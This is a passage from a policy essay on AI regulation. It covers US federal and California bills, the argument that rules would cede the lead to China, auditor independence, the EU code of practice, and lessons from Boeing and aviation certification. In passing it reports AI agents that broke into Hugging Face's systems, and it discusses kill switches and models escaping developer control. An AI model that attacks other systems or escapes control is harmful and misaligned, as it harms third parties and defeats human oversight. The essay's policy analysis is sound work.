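| **Main duties** | Safety assessments, independent audits, incident reports | Tests, published safety plans, outside evaluations, incident reports | Binding standards set by the government, independent audits |
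| **Who can stop a model** | The Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Not specified |
| **State laws** | July version overrides some; November version keeps stricter ones | Overrides some | Keeps stricter ones |

Anthropic's draft bill is narrower than Amodei's essay might suggest. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, explains that a judge could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable danger that it would soon cause over $1 billion in damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. The firm notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused damage on that scale. But the government could act before such a disaster, because the test is about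 what a model might do next.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect companies from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic has good reason to want that protection. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably have had to persuade a judge before suspending Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act alone against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is faster but easier to misuse.

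Some lawmakers want to go much further. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a new agency existed to oversee it. The more modest AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems. In September the Senate blocked a similar bill from the Republican John Kennedy.

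Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants stronger AI rules, thinks a bill could get 60 Senate votes, but that overriding a veto might require weakening it until it was not very useful. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he suggests starting with measures both parties like, such as protecting model weights from Chinese theft, and adding rules to bills Congress must pass. Whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports might also win enough support. These measures would give officials more information, but none would make a company delay a dangerous model.

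Democrats still disagree about how to proceed. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes by the end of November. The resulting bill would probably be stronger but less likely to become law. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), lawmakers had not agreed by early December on whether federal rules should override state ones, or on which ideas belonged in a final bill.

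### Would binding rules hand the lead to China?

A law that slows American developers does not slow Chinese ones. If American companies progress 10% more slowly and their Chinese rivals keep their pace, the American lead shrinks by about five weeks a year, so a four-month lead would be gone in a little over three years. With a 30% slowdown, it would be gone in about 13 months. Chinese developers might then release equally powerful models under rules that Americans had no part in making.

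Even supporters of a slowdown accept part of this argument. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) points out that Amodei does not want democratic countries to slow down by more than America's lead over China. Trump says of the race, "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser."

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, disputes this argument. He calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that it depends on three false assumptions.

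The first is that extra speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If rivals catch up so quickly, a country gives up its safeguards for an advantage that soon disappears. But a small gap makes delay more dangerous for the leader, so the same figures can be used to argue for moving faster. Which argument is stronger depends largely on whether a brief lead at a critical moment would give a country permanent power, and nobody knows whether it would.

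Abiri also disputes the claim that deregulation makes companies faster, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. Abiri cites research that found environmental rules had only small effects on competitiveness. That research is weaker evidence for AI, because a car maker can sell a cleaner car for years, while an AI model can be out of date within months. Still, the existing frontier laws mostly require plans, tests and reports, which a company can prepare while it builds a model. The China argument is therefore weak against these laws, but much stronger against a mandatory waiting period or a ban on superintelligence.

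Finally, supporters of deregulation assume that winning faster makes a country safer. Abiri argues that poorly protected models give a country's enemies better tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that a race could end with systems nobody can control. The attack on Hugging Face supports part of his case, because an American company's agents broke into another American company's systems. Weak protection of model weights would also help China directly, so a law requiring better security could preserve the American lead.

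The Chinese government also regulates its own companies, though mostly for political content. A binding domestic rule does not by itself cause a country to fall behind its competitors.

AI companies also have an interest in talking about China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces such talk back to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg, facing Senate questions about Facebook's misuse of personal data, warned that restricting technology such as facial recognition could leave America behind China. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that the country that brought AI into its armed forces fastest would win. His company received a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America "must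 win the AI war".

A self-interested claim can still be true, and Chinese models have improved quickly. Biden's officials restricted chip exports partly because of the same argument, so it has also supported stricter rules. *Transformer* discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The argument's history is still a good reason to ask a company which particular rule would slow the country enough to lose its lead, and by how many weeks.

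This kind of pressure can also arise without China. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in arguing for voluntary self-regulation instead, so that European companies could compete. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) connects the change to the rise of the French developer Mistral. Cédric O, a co-founder of Mistral and former French minister, had warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". The EU kept the duties on general-purpose models anyway, which shows that a legislature can resist a national champion. But in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue.

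### Slowness, capture and expertise

Legislatures are slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and most of the high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027, more than six and a half years later. ChatGPT appeared while the Act was still being negotiated, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Amodei complained in June that "AI is advancing at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly".

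Some lawmakers have moved quickly. California passed SB 53 in about nine months and put it into force three months later, and the law requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. Congress could set goals in a statute and let an agency revise the technical details to keep up with new models, although a hostile administration could use the same flexibility to weaken the rules. Slow lawmaking also helps once a good law exists, because the law's defenders have time to stop a repeal.

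Large companies may also shape the rules to suit themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. In *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, Gabriela Ramos, who used to lead UNESCO's work on AI ethics, suspects that Amodei's plan for pacing AI could be an attempt to avoid government regulation. Others accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic's draft bill exempts smaller developers, which weakens that accusation. The bill's high bar for stopping a model and its override of state laws are better grounds for suspicion.

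AI companies also spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI helped launch a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. Such spending can shape public law, but companies that regulate themselves already write the rules and have no regulator to capture. When a legislature makes the rules, opponents can at least read the bill, propose changes and sue the agency that applies the law. They can also win, as the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate showed.

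Officials may not understand the technology well enough to regulate it. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told NBC that the debate about kill switches "shows how nontechnical various people are". He thought AI systems could not yet seize computers and resist being shut down, and he preferred mandatory monitoring to kill switches. The government's suspension of two Anthropic models in June was also clumsy, because it restricted people by nationality instead of fixing a fault.

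A legislature can hire experts, as it does for medicines and aircraft, or require companies to supply the evidence. Developers also have gaps in their knowledge. OpenAI took days to realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports mandatory audits, told AP that as models improve, it is "getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". A regulator would face the same difficulty, but it would not lose sales by admitting that nobody yet knew whether a model was safe.

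## Can company rules be combined with public enforcement?

Under co-regulation, a regulator sets or approves the rules, private specialists do most of the model testing, and the state steps in when a company fails to meet the rules. American nuclear power already works much like this. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants, backed by a federal regulator. California, Illinois and the EU have each built parts of such a system for AI.

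### How the system works, step by step

Suppose a state wants to turn Company A's thirty-day test into a rule with public backing. A complete system has five steps:

1. The legislature sets the aim, for example that no company may release a model that can break into computer networks by itself.
2. A public body accredits private auditors and removes those that do poor work.
3. An accredited auditor tests the company's model and its safety procedures.
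4. The auditor sends its findings to the public body as well as to the company.
5. The public body can fine a company that fails, or halt its model.

An example with invented numbers shows how these steps depend on one another. Company A would gain $500 million by skipping its tests, and the fine is $600 million. The auditor has an 80% chance of noticing and then a 90% chance of telling the public body, so the chance of punishment is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The expected fine is $432 million, which is $68 million less than A gains by cheating. If the public body can also halt the model, A keeps the $500 million only in the 28% of cases where it escapes punishment. Its expected gain falls to $140 million, and cheating costs it an expected $292 million overall.

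| A's expected gain from skipping the tests | Fine only | Fine and halt |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor reports 90% of what it notices | $68 million | −$292 million |
| Auditor reports 50% of what it notices | $260 million | $60 million |

An auditor that is reluctant to upset its client can therefore make cheating worthwhile even when the penalties are severe.

There is good evidence that auditors become reluctant to report violations when the company chooses and pays them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists described a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own auditors, who tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and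 rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. A test of an AI model is harder to recheck than a chimney reading, but a government could assign and pay AI auditors the same way.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a version with more competition in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would license several private regulators, require every AI company to buy the services of one, and judge the regulators by their results. Competition might encourage the regulators to invent better tests. But companies would also have a reason to pick the most lenient regulator, so the design depends on a government willing to take licences away.

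### California's auditors

California has focused mainly on auditors so far. On 9 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with California law to register with the state.

According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not have a financial interest that would impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign someone who was responsible for the same matter at the company in the previous 12 months. If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the register and refer it to the attorney general.

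Neither law requires an AI developer to have an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author, calls the law a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a company pay its own verifier at market rates, provided that the payment does not depend on the result. The verifier must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but need not report what it found at each company. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable, so the penalties fall on bad auditors rather than on developers with unsafe models.

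SB 813 gives companies one reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may count an audit in the company's favour. This could make careful audits more common, but could also help a company that had bought a lenient one.

Legislators considered a stronger version of SB 813 with a state commission that would have published both minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. The final law has no such commission. California does require audits in a different field. A law that Newsom signed the next day makes companion-chatbot operators undergo independent child-safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

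None of this was in operation by December 2026. SB 813 had given the state until January 2028 to publish its criteria for verifiers. Newsom brought that deadline forward to 1 May 2027 in State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which also set a deadline of 1 December 2027 for the auditor register. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029.

The same order asked experts how to strengthen the state's laws, and Newsom released their proposals on 18 November. These would add most of the missing steps. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing while they train, develop and deploy their models. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns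 of dangerous AI models* adds that auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings.

In an emergency, officials could order an immediate shutdown. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. These limits would have been useful in June, when the federal government's clumsy order led Anthropic to turn off two models for everyone.

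The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. A month earlier, Rif Saurous of METR had explained the problem to state senators, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

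The proposals need the legislature's approval, and Newsom will not be governor when it decides. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported one of the report's smaller ideas during his campaign, public funding for a state computing service, but his view of the shutdown power will matter more.

Public enforcement may also be underfunded. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) estimated the cost of an earlier version of the auditor law at $5 million to $10 million a year. Anthropic's reported contract with Accenture, one of its evaluators, averages $200 million a year. An agency with so much less money than the auditors would struggle to check their work.

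California can also punish a company without an audit. In the week of the proposals, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks its agents had carried out, according to CalMatters. But a lawsuit comes after the harm and may take years.

### Illinois and the European code

Illinois has gone further than California by making audits compulsory. Frontier developers there will need an independent compliance audit every year from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. The requirement covers even companies that would never volunteer for an audit. Auditors checking compliance can still miss a danger that the rules do not mention. In the chemical industry, outside certifiers made no measurable difference to companies' pollution when they mainly checked management systems.

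The EU has the most complete combined system in operation. Its AI Act sets the duties for general-purpose models, and a code of practice explains how a company can meet them. Independent experts wrote the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including the companies, and the European Commission approved it in August 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most powerful models.

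The original signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral, but no leading Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code makes it easier for a company to show that it obeys the law. The Commission focuses on checking that signatories follow the code, and may count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. Meta, which has not signed, has to prove by other means that it meets the same duties, and can expect more requests for information. The EU thus gets companies to help write the detailed rules while keeping the decision about whether to have rules at all.

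A company that follows the safety chapter sends the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a report on each of its most powerful models. It must normally have outside evaluators test each of these models, but it chooses and pays them. It can skip outside testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. If an evaluator is weak, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can then order the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

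The Commission has had the power to fine these companies for only four months, so it is too early to know whether it would use its strongest powers against a large American developer. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American technology companies, so a fine could start a trade dispute.

### Evaluators inside the companies

According to Amodei, Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised to admit. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive pledged to match that promise. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a similar start by early December. The White House Accord's auditors are a separate arrangement.

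Evaluators who work inside a company can see unreleased models and talk to staff, so they may notice problems that a yearly audit would miss. But the company chooses them, pays them and can end the arrangement, and no public body has to act on what they find.

METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how much even a respected evaluator can depend on an AI company. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The model METR used was from the same family as the agents that had carried out the attack. There is no sign that OpenAI's help softened the findings, which were embarrassing for the company. Still, OpenAI could have made the investigation much harder by refusing to help.

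| | Must a company take part? | Who chooses and pays the auditor? | Who sees the findings? | What can follow a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 laws | No | The company | The company | The audit may count in a lawsuit |
| California's November proposals | Yes | The company pays; the state might choose | State regulators | Emergency shutdown |
| EU code | No, but the Act's duties are binding | The company | The EU's AI Office | Fines, restriction or recall |
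| Embedded evaluators | No | The company | The evaluators and the company | Evaluators can report incidents |

Voluntary access can also make it easier to pass a law later. In his order, Newsom asked whether California should require large developers to have state-designated verifiers on site. If Anthropic's evaluators can work without leaking secrets or delaying research, companies will find it harder to argue that such a rule is impractical.

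### Checks that need someone outside the industry

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty methods of governing AI models while people are using them. They include recording who makes each request, proving which model produced an answer, and suspending a dangerous system. Some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. The paper also considers how each method fits four arrangements: domestic regulation, agreements between countries, industry self-regulation, and rules run by cloud platforms and marketplaces.

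Ansari defines an arrangement by who holds authority and what tools that actor has to secure compliance. Pure self-regulation then means that the industry holds both the authority and the tools. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the term, because a company that submits to an independent certifier has given up some of its authority.

Ansari's scale has a rating for methods that cannot work because an arrangement lacks the basic conditions they need. Pure self-regulation has this problem with any check that needs a trusted third party, because it doesn't include one. For example, a company can produce a certificate stating which model it is running, but a rival has little reason to believe it if the company also controls the certifier. Governments that cooperate can set up shared certification bodies, which Ansari thinks no single country can do alone.

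Cloud platforms are a partial substitute. Google's platform keeps records of requests and answers for 60 days when customers use certain Anthropic models, regardless of Anthropic's own data retention policy. Google competes with Anthropic and has invested in it, so it is not neutral, but it may catch misuse that Anthropic misses. A regulator could also send a shutdown order to the platforms that host a model. Neither measure works when someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

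Better technology would not solve every problem. Ansari found no method adequate against a powerful state that runs the model itself. Someone who retrains a model can also remove its built-in safeguards. Most of the ratings are one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty methods for readiness, giving the same score on five and differing by one point on the other two.

### What went wrong at Boeing

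The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees itself, and they reported to FAA staff. In 2009 it gave Boeing the authority to select and manage them.

Two years later Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. It wanted to spare airlines the expense of retraining pilots in simulators. New software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development, and some of the FAA officials responsible for assessing the aircraft did not know. The FAA also left much of the certification work to Boeing's own staff. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

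A congressional investigation later published the results of a survey Boeing conducted in 2016. Of the employees who acted for the FAA and responded, 39% had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. These engineers had a public duty, but Boeing controlled their careers and was in a hurry to catch up with Airbus.

An outside auditor should be more independent than a Boeing engineer, whose position is closer to that of the internal team each company must set up under the White House Accord. But an auditor that earns much of its income from one developer is vulnerable to pressure too. The FAA also approved an aircraft without fully understanding an important part of it, a mistake that independent auditors would not have corrected.

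Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual manufacturer employees who act for it, and can penalise a company that puts improper pressure on them. It must also examine new safety-critical features more closely before it delegates their approval.

Congress kept delegation because the alternative was expensive. The FAA's acting head had estimated in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The FAA took back the final safety checks on each new 737 MAX after the crashes, but in September 2025 it let Boeing's staff resume some of them.

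The reform suggests that private auditors could handle routine checks on AI, while government experts test any new and dangerous ability themselves. This requires a regulator that can hire such experts. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that it takes years to recruit them, set up secure testing and write suitable legal powers, so governments should start before they know which rules they will need. They want governments to spend almost any amount on this preparation but avoid strict rules for now, because governments have often regulated new technologies badly.

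They published their essay in April, before the attack on Hugging Face, and their advice to wait is harder to accept after that summer. Their case for building expertise is stronger, because officials need expertise whether the rules are strict or light.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

A national regulator cannot inspect every developer abroad. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a system modelled on aviation regulation, in which a new international organisation would certify countries rather than companies. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified ones if the goods contained AI or were made using it. They could also stop selling uncertified countries the chips needed to build AI.

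Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits national aviation authorities, and member countries decide how to respond. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration found that Mexico's aviation authority did not meet the standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its top rating in September 2023. The airlines' lost business gave the Mexican government a reason to improve its regulator, much as the Montreal Protocol's trade limits gave countries a reason to join.

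Certifying countries would also reduce the secrecy problem, because the international inspectors would examine a regulator's powers, staff and records and would need to see much less of a company's models. Each country could choose its own methods, such as licensed auditors or state inspectors. The standards could become stricter over time. Belfield, whose related plan would reserve the best chips for countries with certified rules, suggests a country might first require companies to give notice of a large training run, then to assess its risks, and eventually to get official approval.

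The trade ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. A customs officer cannot tell whether a factory used an uncertified model to design a washing machine. Countries would probably have to start with products that are easier to identify, such as paid access to a model. The proposal also leaves out military AI, so a government could develop a dangerous system in a military laboratory without losing its certificate.

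### What would China have to accept?

China would have to let an international body judge its regulators. Its rules mostly concern what AI services tell the Chinese public, so it would also have to extend them to how companies train models and use them internally. The body's inspectors would need evidence that officials enforced those rules against Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as small companies. In return, Chinese developers would get secure access to foreign markets and perhaps to chips.

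China would surely demand a share in writing the standards and insist that the United States be held to them equally. This might be awkward for the United States, which could fail the inspection. It would need a national law on frontier AI before it could credibly ask China to be certified.

If China refused, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and others could certify one another. They would control access to several of the world's richest markets and to most of the equipment for making advanced chips. Certification would protect their citizens from badly tested products. It would also let their companies keep safeguards without losing domestic customers to uncertified rivals, though they could still lose customers elsewhere. China could set up its own bloc and offer cheap or free models to countries that did not want to meet the first group's standards, and each side might then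 relax its rules to attract members.

Rival blocs can also cooperate before they share an institution. The Soviet Union did not join the International Civil Aviation Organization until 1970, 26 years after other countries agreed to create it. By then the Soviet airline Aeroflot and America's Pan Am had been flying between Moscow and New York for two years under a separate agreement. The United States and China could likewise agree to accept some of each other's safety tests while disagreeing on other issues. Aviation officials had an advantage, though, because they could stop an unsafe aircraft when it landed, whereas an open-weight model can reach users in both blocs as soon as someone publishes it.
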